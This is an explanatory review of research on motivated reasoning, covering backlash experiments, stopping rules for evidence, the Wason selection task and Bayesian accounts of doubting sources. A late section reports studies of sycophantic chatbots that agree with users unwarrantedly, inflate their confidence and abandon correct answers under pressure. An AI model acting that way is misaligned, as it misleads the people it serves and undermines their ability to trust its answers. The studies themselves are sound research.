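In a follow-up, *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009) tested a wider range of issues, eight in all, both local and national, and varied the format of the arguments. They again found that opinions hardened and that people showed disconfirmation bias, which depended on political knowledge and strength of feeling. The format made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that earlier researchers failed to find hardening because of the format of their arguments.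 The study doesn't show whether heated arguments work differently from calm ones.

### Large experiments on backlash

Taber and Lodge's theory also predicts that, up to some tipping point, people will become more extreme even when most of what they read contradicts them. Political scientists call it *backlash* when someone reads evidence against their view and ends up holding it more strongly than if they had read nothing. If backlash were common, trying to persuade people with evidence would often do more harm than good.

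Before 2016 the evidence for backlash was thin but much discussed. In one experiment, Nyhan and Reifler found that correcting false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made some people believe them more. According to Guess and Coppock, when Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on different issues, only one produced backlash.

Guess and Coppock then ran three experiments. In each, they measured people's opinions, randomly assigned people to different information, and measured their opinions again. Some people got no information, or got inconclusive or irrelevant material, so the researchers could isolate the information's effect.

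The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando. Participants saw graphs, credited to an invented academic article, showing that gun laws reduced deaths and assaults or that they did not. The minimum wage experiment showed 1,169 people two short videos each, with presenters who included the video blogger John Green and the former US labor secretary Robert Reich. The third experiment rebuilt the 1979 death penalty study, with original materials that Kuhn and Lao had kept from their own replication. Its 686 participants each read two reports, which could both favor deterrence, both contradict it, be inconclusive, or be some mixture. (The last two totals are the corrected ones from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which changes none of the conclusions.)

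The table shows how far people's opinions moved. A positive number means a move toward supporting the policy or believing that it works. For supporters, uncongenial information is evidence against the policy, so a negative number means they moved toward the evidence. For opponents, it is the reverse.

| Opinion measured | Supporters, uncongenial | Supporters, congenial | Opponents, uncongenial | Opponents, congenial |
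|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage, in dollars | -1.70 | +1.40 | +0.60 | -0.70 |
| Raising the minimum wage, 1 to 7 | -0.48 | +0.35 | +0.77 | -0.13 |
| Stricter gun laws, in percentage points | -7 | +1 | +2 | -3 |
| Death penalty reduces crime, 1 to 7, per report | -0.36 | +0.12 | +0.31 | -0.20 |
| In favor of the death penalty, 1 to 7, per report | -0.33 | +0.01 | +0.07 | -0.04 |

All of these estimates show opinions moving in the direction of the evidence, though some are too small to distinguish from zero, such as the effect of pro-death-penalty reports on opponents' support for the death penalty. The experiments also included a broader scale of gun control opinions, which barely changed. The only estimate in the opposite direction came from that scale, and it was tiny.

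Counting that scale, 23 of 24 estimates showed people moving toward the evidence. Guess and Coppock calculated that this would almost never happen by chance if people were equally likely to move away from it. Their calculation treats the estimates as independent, which they are not, because each person answered more than one question, but the overlap would have to be large to explain such a lopsided result. Eleven of the estimates were statistically significant on their own. When the researchers surveyed participants in two of the experiments again at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but not disappeared.

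The experiments cannot show that backlash never happens, because the average opinion can move toward the evidence while a few people move away from it. Guess and Coppock looked for such people with a statistical method that searches many characteristics at once, including party, ideology and strength of opinion. They found nobody whose predicted backlash was distinguishable from zero, but the search would have missed anyone whose backlash was unrelated to those characteristics.

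Coppock (2021) goes further in *Persuasion in Parallel*. Drawing on many randomized experiments, he argues that people on opposite sides respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. For example, supporters of immigration who read a case for it become slightly more supportive, and so do opponents who read it. If you plot each group's support against the information it received, you get two parallel lines, far apart.

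Coppock separates how far apart groups' opinions are from how each group responds to new information. On a graph, the first is the distance between the groups' lines and the second is their slope. He suspects that the distance comes mainly from people following the lead of their own group and from the two sides hearing different information. He thinks earlier researchers found backlash because their designs were weak. That criticism is hard to answer for the 1979 study. Taber and Lodge did measure opinions directly, so the case against their study rests more on the missing comparison group.

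### Rating an argument as weak and still moving toward it

Opinion changes of this kind are consistent with the low ratings people give arguments they disagree with, because ratings and opinion changes measure different things.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and then reads a study which found that it does. If she took the study at face value, she might move to 45%. Instead she looks for faults, decides that the researchers compared too few states, and moves only to 33%. She sincerely rates the study 2 out of 7 for how convincing it is, but she has still moved three percentage points toward its conclusion, because even weak evidence gives her some reason to change her estimate.

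For her to finish below 30%, her objections would have to do more than cancel the study's effect. Objections to the study's method cannot do this, because even if the study is worthless, she should stay at 30%. Objections to the conclusion could in principle push her lower. For example, she might recall that murder rates fell in a state without executions. But that was presumably already part of why she said 30%, so she should not count it again.

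A model proposed by the political scientist John Zaller gives a well-known reason to think that opposing arguments might harden opinions. In his model, people answer survey questions by putting together an opinion from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than looking up a stored answer. An argument they dislike brings counterarguments to mind, so for a while their considerations may be more hostile to the argument than before. Guess and Coppock point out that the model therefore allows for backlash among well-informed people. It also allows for no backlash, because the new argument is among the considerations too. The experiments suggest that opinions usually move slightly toward the new argument.

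This also helps explain why the 1979 students said they had moved further toward their own side. They had just read two studies and criticized one much more harshly, so it would be natural for them to conclude that the evidence had strengthened their case. Asking people how much their views have changed encourages that inference in a way that asking for their current views before and after the reading does not.

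### Heated arguments and firmly held beliefs

Guess and Coppock admit that their materials were rather sterile, and speculate that people might harden their opinions when the two sides are insulting each other. Taber and Lodge would agree, since in their theory the bias begins with a feeling. Some later evidence supports both ideas.

*Confronting Core Issues* looked for polarization where it seemed most likely, on the political issues that participants said mattered most to them. The study used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write arguments against each person's own position. Contentious and vitriolic arguments hardened people's views, but calm ones did not. A survey experiment, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, points in a similar direction, though it concerns evidence becoming less persuasive, not backfiring.

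Opinions can harden after abuse without any extra fault-finding. A reader who encounters insults may decide the writer isn't worth listening to, or may want to show that they won't be bullied. So these experiments show that polarization happens, and give some evidence about when, but they do not show that disconfirmation bias causes it.

Researchers have also tested calm arguments on people who believe conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Psychologists have often assumed that these believers are too committed for counterevidence to reach them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) continued a line of experiments in which believers discuss their theory with an AI system that argues against it. Participants first describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and say why, and an AI system condenses this into one statement.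 They rate their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

In the second of the two new experiments, with 903 people, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the conversation. It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Neither telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the exchange as a debate noticeably weakened the effect. Instructing the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments did weaken it, with confidence falling by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard conversation.

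Participants argued with a machine about a theory they believed strongly, often after describing the evidence for it in their own words. Belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had started out most certain. In the first experiment, it also fell by about 8 points on average among people who said the theory was very important to how they understood the world. One would expect the machine's arguments to have failed with these people if a threat to a belief reliably set off a search for objections that protected it.

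One result looks more like disconfirmation bias. Before the conversation in the second experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that the arguments they had previously heard against their belief were weak or unconvincing. Those who agreed more strongly changed their minds less. The effect averaged about 13 points and was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement. The number of counterarguments people had heard before made no difference.

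The AI's arguments moved these participants less than others, perhaps because they habitually find fault with arguments and had dismissed earlier ones too. If they had only been unlucky and heard bad arguments before, a good one should have moved them more than it moved others. But the evidence for this difference is weak. Costello and his colleagues tested for it after seeing the data, along with many other possible influences, and their Bayesian analysis gave a ratio of 0.84, meaning the data were slightly better explained by no difference. Even if the difference is real, it shows that these participants were slower to change their minds, not that they became surer of the theory.

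Conspiracy believers are a special group, and the AI was arguing for something true. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Some of these researchers had argued that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, others that the two sides are equally rigid, and others that the extremes on both sides are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways psychologists have measured rigidity and found only one that they all accepted: how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

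In two experiments, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements, such as the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read a short report of research supporting the statement and rated it again. Depending on the topic, 54 to 68% of people rated the statement more accurate than before, and 11 to 25% rated it less accurate. The average shift was about 13 to 20 points out of 100 for both liberals and conservatives, with liberals moving two or three points more.

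Politically extreme people were slightly more resistant. Those one standard deviation more extreme than average moved 1 to 1.5 points less. The researchers had spent their careers developing theories of who is rigid, but the differences were so small that they concluded psychologists should stop asking who is rigid in general and instead ask in which situations ideology matters.

Some of those who moved away from the evidence may have been showing backlash, but people asked the same question twice often give slightly different answers, and the study had no comparison group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence. Without that group, some of the movement toward the evidence may also have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Bowes and her colleagues mention this risk, which applies especially to uncongenial statements, where a polite participant might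 concede a few points.

### Does the extra scrutiny slow people down?

If backlash is rare, disconfirmation bias could still make people move less toward an argument they dislike than toward one they like. The evidence on this milder effect is less settled than the evidence on backlash.

Dickinson (2022), in *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, repeated Taber and Lodge's gun control ratings with 611 Americans, about half of them conservative and half liberal, and found the same bias. He then gave the same people statements on twelve issues, such as crime and border security. For each issue, they rated how big a problem it was from 0 to 100, read a randomly chosen statement that made the problem sound bigger or smaller, and rated it again. Their opinions moved in the direction of the statement, but less so when it was further from what they already thought. A statement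 30 points more at odds with a person's view had about 9 or 10% less influence.

Dickinson used each person's first rating both to calculate their distance from the statement and to predict their second rating, so how much of the effect remains would depend partly on the exact form of his equation. His participants also reported their moods, and uncongenial material made them feel worse. In the gun control task, those who felt worse gave more biased ratings. But in the task that measured changes of opinion, mood did not reliably predict how much people resisted, which is more evidence that what happens to ratings need not happen to opinions.

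Guess and Coppock's results do not show the same slowing. In most rows of the table above, people moved further in response to uncongenial information than to congenial information, probably because of the limits of the scales. About 93% of the people who had supported stricter gun laws still did so without seeing any information, so favorable information could hardly raise that number, while unfavorable information had plenty of room to lower it. Supporters of the death penalty likewise began near the top of the seven-point scale. The comparison therefore cannot show whether readers discounted the uncongenial evidence.

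Even mild discounting of uncongenial arguments could harden opinions without any backlash. If a congenial argument moves someone three points toward their own side and an uncongenial one of the same quality moves them only two points back, they end up one point more extreme, although they moved toward each argument. So an experiment showing that people follow one-sided evidence does not refute Taber and Lodge's finding that people became more extreme after reading a balanced set.

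Two of Guess and Coppock's experiments included people who got one item from each side, which is the better test of whether opinions harden. In the death penalty experiment, supporters who read one report on each side ended up about 0.28 points more convinced that executions reduce crime than supporters who read two inconclusive reports. Opponents also ended up more convinced, by about 0.30 points, and only the opponents' change was statistically reliable. In the minimum wage experiment, people who watched one video on each side wanted a higher minimum wage than people who watched irrelevant videos, by about 60 cents among opponents of a higher wage and 49 cents among supporters. In both experiments the two camps moved in the same direction, and the gap between them hardly changed.

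One result in the minimum wage experiment does look like opinions moving apart. The wages people asked for varied much more after one pair of opposing videos than after the irrelevant videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77. Some people may have raised the wage they wanted while others lowered it. Guess and Coppock note that the spread would also widen if everyone moved in the expected direction but some moved much further than others, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. The comparison is also fairly rough because only 93 people watched the irrelevant videos.

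On balance, disconfirmation bias clearly affects how people judge arguments but has a much smaller effect on what they believe afterwards. It probably makes some people slower to change their minds, mostly those who feel strongly or have learned to expect bad arguments from the other side. There is little sign that calmly presented evidence makes them surer of their original views. When opinions do harden, choosing one-sided reading or encountering a hostile tone explains it at least as well as searching for objections does.

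But people can move toward an argument without being won over by it. In the second conspiracy experiment, confidence fell by almost 15 points on average, a large effect by the standards of this research. Even so, about 77% of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale did not end up below it. Their confidence had dropped, but if forced to choose between true and false, most would presumably still have said true.

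## Why agreeable arguments are accepted with little checking

Edwards and Smith explained why people start searching for objections, but not why they stop. This matters because two people who both read the evidence fairly can still reach opposite conclusions if one stops looking sooner.

### Two standards of evidence

According to *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking, in effect, "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. The answer to the first question is usually yes, because nearly every claim has some evidence for it, and the answer to the second is usually no, because nearly all evidence has some weakness.

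Dawson and colleagues compare how people judge arguments with American courts, which cleared O. J. Simpson of murder in a criminal trial and held him responsible in a civil one. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Each standard is sensible in its place, but people go wrong when they pick the standard according to the conclusion they want.

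Gilovich's contrast amounts to people gathering evidence until it passes a threshold, which is lower for the conclusion they want. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a landlord and a tenant both want to know whether rent control makes housing scarcer. The landlord hopes it does, and the tenant hopes it doesn't. Both start at 50% and read the same studies in the same order. Both correctly assume that each study has a two-in-three chance of being right, so each study that finds scarcity doubles the odds and each study that finds none halves them. Each will accept the answer they want at 80% certainty, but the other answer only at about 94%.

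| Study | Finding | Chance that rent control makes housing scarcer | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scarcer | 67% | Reads on | Reads on |
| 2 | Scarcer | 80% | Stops and accepts | Reads on |
| 3 | Not scarcer | 67% | | Reads on |
| 4 | Not scarcer | 50% | | Reads on |
| 5 | Not scarcer | 33% | | Reads on |
| 6 | Not scarcer | 20% | | Stops and rejects |

The two give each study the same weight. After the second study both put the chance at 80%, and the landlord would also have ended at 20% if she had read the other four.

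If they could keep reading such studies indefinitely, the landlord would eventually accept a false claim of this kind 24% of the time, and the tenant 5%. But the tenant would also reject 24% of the true ones, compared with 5% for the landlord. Demanding more evidence for claims they dislike therefore helps people avoid false ones but also makes them reject more true ones.

The landlord's 80% is a fair estimate given what she has read. If half of all such claims are true, four out of five of those she accepts will be true. But she would be wrong to treat the question as closed or to assume that the tenant read the studies unfairly.

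Wishes could also affect a conclusion through the gains and losses attached to each belief. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models motivated reasoning as a Bayesian decision in which the conclusion depends on these gains and losses as well as the evidence.

In its simplest form, stopping early can't explain every result so far. Taber and Lodge made all their students rate the same eight arguments, so nobody could skip the last few. But people can also stop early within a single argument, if the evidence they gather includes their own thoughts. A reader who likes the conclusion can stop after finding one decent reason in the argument, while a reader who dislikes it keeps thinking until they find an objection.

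### How long people keep looking

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested the stopping rule directly in 1992. The Decision Science News blog post *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a newspaper article in which the psychologist Dan Gilbert later described two of their procedures.

In one experiment, people put a drop of saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had it, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People for whom no change was good news accepted the result much sooner than those who were hoping for green.

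People who feel well may also have been surprised to learn that they were ill, and surprise alone is a reason to double-check. The other procedure is less open to this objection. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of information one at a time, and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was very unfavorable, and people who liked the student turned over more cards than people who disliked the student, who stopped after a few.

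The number of cards measures when people stopped more directly than reading time does. But Gilbert's description includes no neutral group, so it is unclear whether people who disliked the student stopped unusually early or people who liked the student continued unusually long.

People also use the extra time to think of alternative explanations. *Motivated Thinking*, a review chapter by Molden and Higgins, reports that participants in experiments by Ditto and his colleagues came up with more of them for unfavorable results than for favorable ones, without being asked to.

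In most studies of prior belief, people arrive with their views already formed, along with related knowledge and habits that could also affect how they judge an argument. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) avoids this problem by creating the preference in the laboratory. The researchers induced stronger or weaker preferences for a brand, then showed people a message that agreed or disagreed with their preference. In both experiments, people processed the unwelcome message more systematically. The preferences were only minutes old and couldn't rest on years of one-sided reading, so this is good evidence that preference alone can produce the difference.

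Shoppers may search for information fairly and still be too easily satisfied by what they find. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumer choices in which people who had not yet chosen showed no tendency to look for information supporting the option they were leaning toward.

### Good news from an unreliable test

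Checking also determines whether people notice how good the evidence is. Molden and Higgins describe an experiment, published by Ditto and four colleagues in 1998, in which all participants were told they had tested positive for TAA, a fictitious enzyme. The researchers told half of them that TAA was good for their health and the other half that it was bad. The researchers also told some people that the test's false-positive rate, the share of people without the enzyme whom it wrongly flags, was 10%, and others that it was 0.05%.

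These rates should lead to very different conclusions. Suppose one person in twenty has the enzyme and the test never misses it. Of 1,000 people tested, 50 would correctly test positive. With a 10% false-positive rate, another 95 would test positive by mistake, so only about a third of the positive results would be right. With a 0.05% rate, there would be less than one false positive on average, and about 99% of positive results would be right.

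People who thought the enzyme was good for them judged the test highly valid whichever rate they had heard. People who thought it was harmful largely dismissed the less reliable test and rated the more reliable one only somewhat higher.

The people with good news were right about the reliable test and wrong about the unreliable one because they ignored the difference in reliability. The people with bad news took it into account, but by the calculation above their judgments should have moved much further.

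The threshold account fits this if people consider reliability only when they want a reason to doubt. Everyone had only one test result each, but people with good news could stop thinking before the error rate affected their judgment.

Ditto and his colleagues also gave some participants a cognitive load, a second task that takes up attention, to limit the extra effort they could make. Those participants were much less critical of unfavorable evidence. This is the strongest evidence that criticism takes effort, because limiting the effort removed most of the criticism. It also suggests that people accept welcome results by default, because nothing prompts them to check.

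Skepticism also depends on how much is at stake. Molden and Higgins describe a 1987 study in which Kunda gave people an article linking caffeine to serious health problems in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. When a similar article described only mild problems, the women who consumed a lot were no more skeptical than anyone else.

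The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related pattern in how people treat predictions. People thought of ways a failed prediction from their favorite theory had nearly come true, but not of ways a successful one had nearly failed. They did this even though a lucky success is as weak a test of the theory as an unlucky failure.

### Looking for the card that breaks the rule

Dawson and colleagues used a logic puzzle to show that an unwelcome claim can make people reason better. In the selection task, invented by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

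The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is useless, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Typically only about 20% of people get this right. Most of the others turn over the 4 or forget the 7.

Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Its questions led nearly everyone to score clearly high or clearly low. Some students then read that scientists were testing, on a group of monks and rabbis, whether everyone with high scores had died early. Others read the same claim about low scores. The students saw four cards, one for each of four of these men. Each card showed either the man's score or whether he had died early or late, and the students chose two cards to turn over.

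Of the students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Nearly everyone picked the obvious card, the one for a man with the score in question, so the groups differed in whether they also picked the card for the man who had died late. Someone who took the obvious card and then a second one at random would be right a third of the time, so the unthreatened students did worse than chance. They apparently preferred a card that could only be consistent with the claim.

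In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as "All women are bad drivers", and could choose as many cards as they needed. 52% chose correctly when the stereotype was a negative one about their own group, compared with 16% for negative stereotypes about other groups, 14% for positive ones about their own group and 20% for positive ones about others. Students know the stereotypes about their own group better, but this didn't help them with the positive ones, so familiarity can't explain the higher rate.

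These results suggest that many students who fail the task are capable of solving it. In the first experiment, Dawson and colleagues assigned the claims at random, so the two groups should have been about equally good at logic. A general lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the failures either, since Dawson and colleagues report that people offered money for the right answer try hard and still mostly fail. Students who wanted the claim to be false knew where to look, because people who want to reject a rule look for exceptions to it.

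Dawson and colleagues don't think the threatened students became better at logic. They doubt the advantage would carry over to a puzzle about letters and numbers, because the students were thinking that the claim could not be right, not that they should look for counterexamples. About half of them still failed, so a strong wish to refute a claim doesn't guarantee that people will find a way to do it.

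Unlike most of the experiments, the study of 80 students also included people who had no stake in the claim. Students testing a flattering stereotype about their own group did about as badly as students testing a stereotype about someone else, and both did about as badly as people usually do. The groups were small, with only 14 students testing a flattering stereotype, but the results suggest that people start with low standards and raise them for unwelcome claims, rather than lowering them for welcome ones.

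A later study, *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015), applied a version of Wason's task to claims like those political pundits make, such as that the incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops. It tested people just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election. The results depended on a combination of factors, including people's ideology and which winner the claim predicted, so Dawson's simple pattern may not fully apply to political arguments.

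Dawson and colleagues stress that the higher standard can be met. In their other studies, people reluctant to accept a claim did accept it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid. This fits the finding that people usually shift their views toward evidence they dislike.

### Rejecting one's own argument

People find few arguments more agreeable than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people treat their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them.

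In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with their earlier answer, alongside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the two answers. People who had answered wrongly saw the right answer presented as theirs, and their own answer and explanation presented as the other participant's. People who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer presented as theirs.

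About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers left them out. A second experiment, with 174 people, added a quick first answer before the explanation. These are the results for people who had not noticed the switch:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
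| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

More than half rejected an argument they had been satisfied with a few minutes earlier, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. As a result, the share who answered the switched problem correctly rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

In the second experiment, writing the argument had barely improved people's answers. Only 23 of 164 people changed their quick answer while explaining it, and those who had been wrong were not significantly more likely to change than those who had been right. So seeing the problem a second time was not enough to help them.

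The total rejection rate may overstate how carefully people checked the argument, because they could reject it without reading it, just by keeping the answer that the screen showed as theirs. The gap in rejection rates between good and bad arguments is better evidence, since laziness alone would produce the same rate for both. Even so, some people who had originally been wrong may just have recognized the right answer when the screen showed it as their own.

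The analysis also overrepresents people who had been wrong, because those who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch and be excluded. This raises the overall rejection rate but should matter less for the separate rates.

The switch made people think both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement mattered most, because people also check other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. That seems plausible, but to separate the two, researchers would need to show people an argument of their own that they still agree with, under a stranger's name.

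As with the tenant, closer checking led people to reject some good arguments along with many bad ones. Around four in ten people rejected an argument that had led them to the right answer.

The results fit a theory by Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers, and Dan Sperber that people reason best in discussion with others. According to this theory, speakers can reasonably offer the first argument that comes to mind, because a listener who disagrees will point out its flaws and the speaker can then improve it. Listeners need to be more careful because they might be misled.

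### Chatbots that take the user's side

This arrangement fails if the listener never objects. Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when agreement is unwarranted, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. Someone talking to such a chatbot is in much the same position as a judge whose AI consultant happens to argue for what the judge already believes.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies of AI sycophancy look at chatbots that accept false claims, while others look at chatbots that take the user's side in a personal quarrel or support the user's political views. The chatbot used for comparison also matters, because a neutral one and one that argues back may have different effects.

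Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a version of the 2, 4, 6 puzzle in which a chatbot supplied the examples. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, 557 participants guessed the rule, said how sure they were and got a new sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the researchers had instructed in different ways.

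| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences than out of the others, which may exaggerate that group's success, but not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

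Batista and Griffiths argue that a perfectly rational person would also be misled here. Suppose you guess that the rule is even numbers going up by two, and the chatbot shows you 8, 10, 12. If it had picked at random from sequences that fit the real rule, this would be good evidence for your guess, because few of the sequences that fit a broader rule like "any even numbers" also go up by two. But the chatbot picked the sequence to match your guess, so it isn't evidence for that guess. In their model, rational people who don't know this each become surer of their own guess after talking to the chatbot, but on average get no closer to the truth.

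This explanation doesn't assume that people want a conclusion to be true or that they hold agreeable evidence to a lower standard. The participants had no stake in a rule about numbers. So people may accept agreeable evidence partly because they don't know it was selected to agree with them. A person who trusts a chatbot to be impartial has no reason to allow for that selection.

People seem to have trouble noticing when a chatbot is siding with them. Batista and Griffiths summarize a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its answers as higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussing personal conflicts became surer that they were in the right, and they preferred the chatbot that validated them.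 According to Batista and Griffiths, they also rated it as less biased, which suggests they hadn't noticed that it was taking their side.

Some people notice flattery when it is heavy enough. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people lost trust in a sycophantic chatbot that was also very friendly, because its agreement seemed fake or manipulative.

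Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with the user even when that made it less accurate. The fourth got no special instructions. They first tested each version by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version's final answers were right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

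Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become the standard. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. The two sycophantic versions scored neither better nor worse than the uninstructed one, although the more agreeable of the two would drop almost any correct answer under pressure.

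The ratings are only indirect evidence about checking. Users can't look up the right answer to a policy question, and someone can be satisfied with a chatbot and still verify what it tells them. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. But people who talked to the accurate version were more likely than those who talked to the uninstructed one to become less confident in their opinion.

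## When extra doubt about opposing arguments is reasonable

Someone with good reasons for a belief also has a reason to doubt arguments against it. It can therefore be reasonable to check opposing arguments harder than agreeable ones, even though psychologists usually treat this as a fault. If your bathroom scale shows that you lost twenty pounds overnight, the scale is probably broken, and it makes sense to weigh yourself again. You wouldn't bother if it showed the same weight as yesterday, although a broken scale could show that too.

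### How far a belief justifies doubting a source

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim and then sees a report about it from a source she doesn't know well. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is good, meaning that its reports are right nine times out of ten. If it isn't good, its reports are right only half the time.

If she were in this position 1,000 times, with a new claim and a new source each time, and her confidence were justified, 900 of the claims would be true and 100 false. Good sources would report on 700 of them, 630 true and 70 false. They would contradict her 63 times by mistake (a tenth of 630) and 63 times correctly (nine tenths of 70). Bad sources would report on the other 300 claims and contradict her half the time, which adds 150. Of these 276 contrary reports, only 126 (46%) would come from good sources, and 198 would be about true claims. So after hearing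 one contrary report, she should be 72% sure of the claim.

The same arithmetic gives the other figures:

| | Before any report | After a supporting report | After a contrary report | After one of each, from different sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true | 90% | 97% | 72% | 90% |
| Chance that the supporting source is good | 70% | 79% | | 76% |
| Chance that the contrary source is good | 70% | | 46% | 37% |

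The reader has done nothing unfair. She thinks worse of the source that contradicted her, but she has still moved 18 points toward its conclusion. After one report of each kind she is back at 90%, because a contrary report lowers the odds by the same factor as a supporting one raises them. She now thinks the source that agreed with her is about twice as likely to be good as the other one. Someone who started at 10% would judge the two sources the other way round and end at 10%.

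Her belief therefore justifies trusting opposing evidence less, but it doesn't justify becoming surer after seeing balanced evidence. People behaved much like this in the better-controlled experiments on the death penalty. They rated unwelcome studies lower, but the two sides' views mostly didn't move further apart.

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler defended such doubt in 1993. He had found that graduate students in science, and later practicing researchers, rated research reports higher when they agreed with the conclusions. Koehler concluded that scientists assume a study was done properly when they agree with its result and become skeptical when they don't. His defense depends on the assumption that what scientists already know is evidence about which studies went wrong.

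In 1999 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green made a similar point about voters. Under Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise probabilities, a person can treat evidence differently depending on whether it fits what she already believes, so a small change of mind doesn't prove bias. But evidence should make her more confident of the opposite conclusion only if she suspects that its source is less reliable than guessing. In the example, even a bad source is only guessing, so no report should have that effect.

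In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) give a general model of someone who suspects that a message may not have come about in the way she was told. Her trust falls whenever the message would be less likely under the account she was given than under the alternative she suspects. For example, you suspect a scam when an acquaintance texts you asking for money, because acquaintances rarely ask, but when a relative sends the same text, you worry about the relative.

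Their model also shows how too much doubt can mislead. If all the sources in the example were good, the reader's confidence would still fall only to 72% after a contrary report, when it should fall to 50%. Even if her 90% beliefs were true nine times out of ten, her confidence after one report would average about 92%, so she would drift toward her own side by doubting sources she should have trusted.

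### Counting the same belief twice

The reader used her belief once, to judge the source's quality and the claim's likelihood together. It is easy to use it again by mistake. If she first lowered her trust in the contrary source to 46%, and then asked how much a report from such a poor source should change her mind, her confidence in the claim would fall to 81% instead of 72%. That would count her belief twice, because it had already lowered her trust in the source.

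If she makes the same mistake with the agreeable source, which she now rates at 79%, the two reports together take her from 90% to 95%. A reader who started at 10% and reasoned the same way would end at 5%. The two readers would move further apart on balanced evidence, and neither would notice anything wrong, since each step looks like ordinary caution about a doubtful source.

Lord, Ross and Lepper held that people who know or strongly assume the truth about something may reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with it. They therefore did not fault their students for putting more trust in the study that supported their opinions, unless the students had held those opinions more firmly than their evidence justified.

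The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, thinks this view is too permissive. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree about a question you have never considered. If your first opinion entitles you to discount whatever you hear next, you will side with whichever authority you consulted first, perhaps because that office was closer to your home. But the order in which you hear two pieces of evidence shouldn't decide what you ought to believe.

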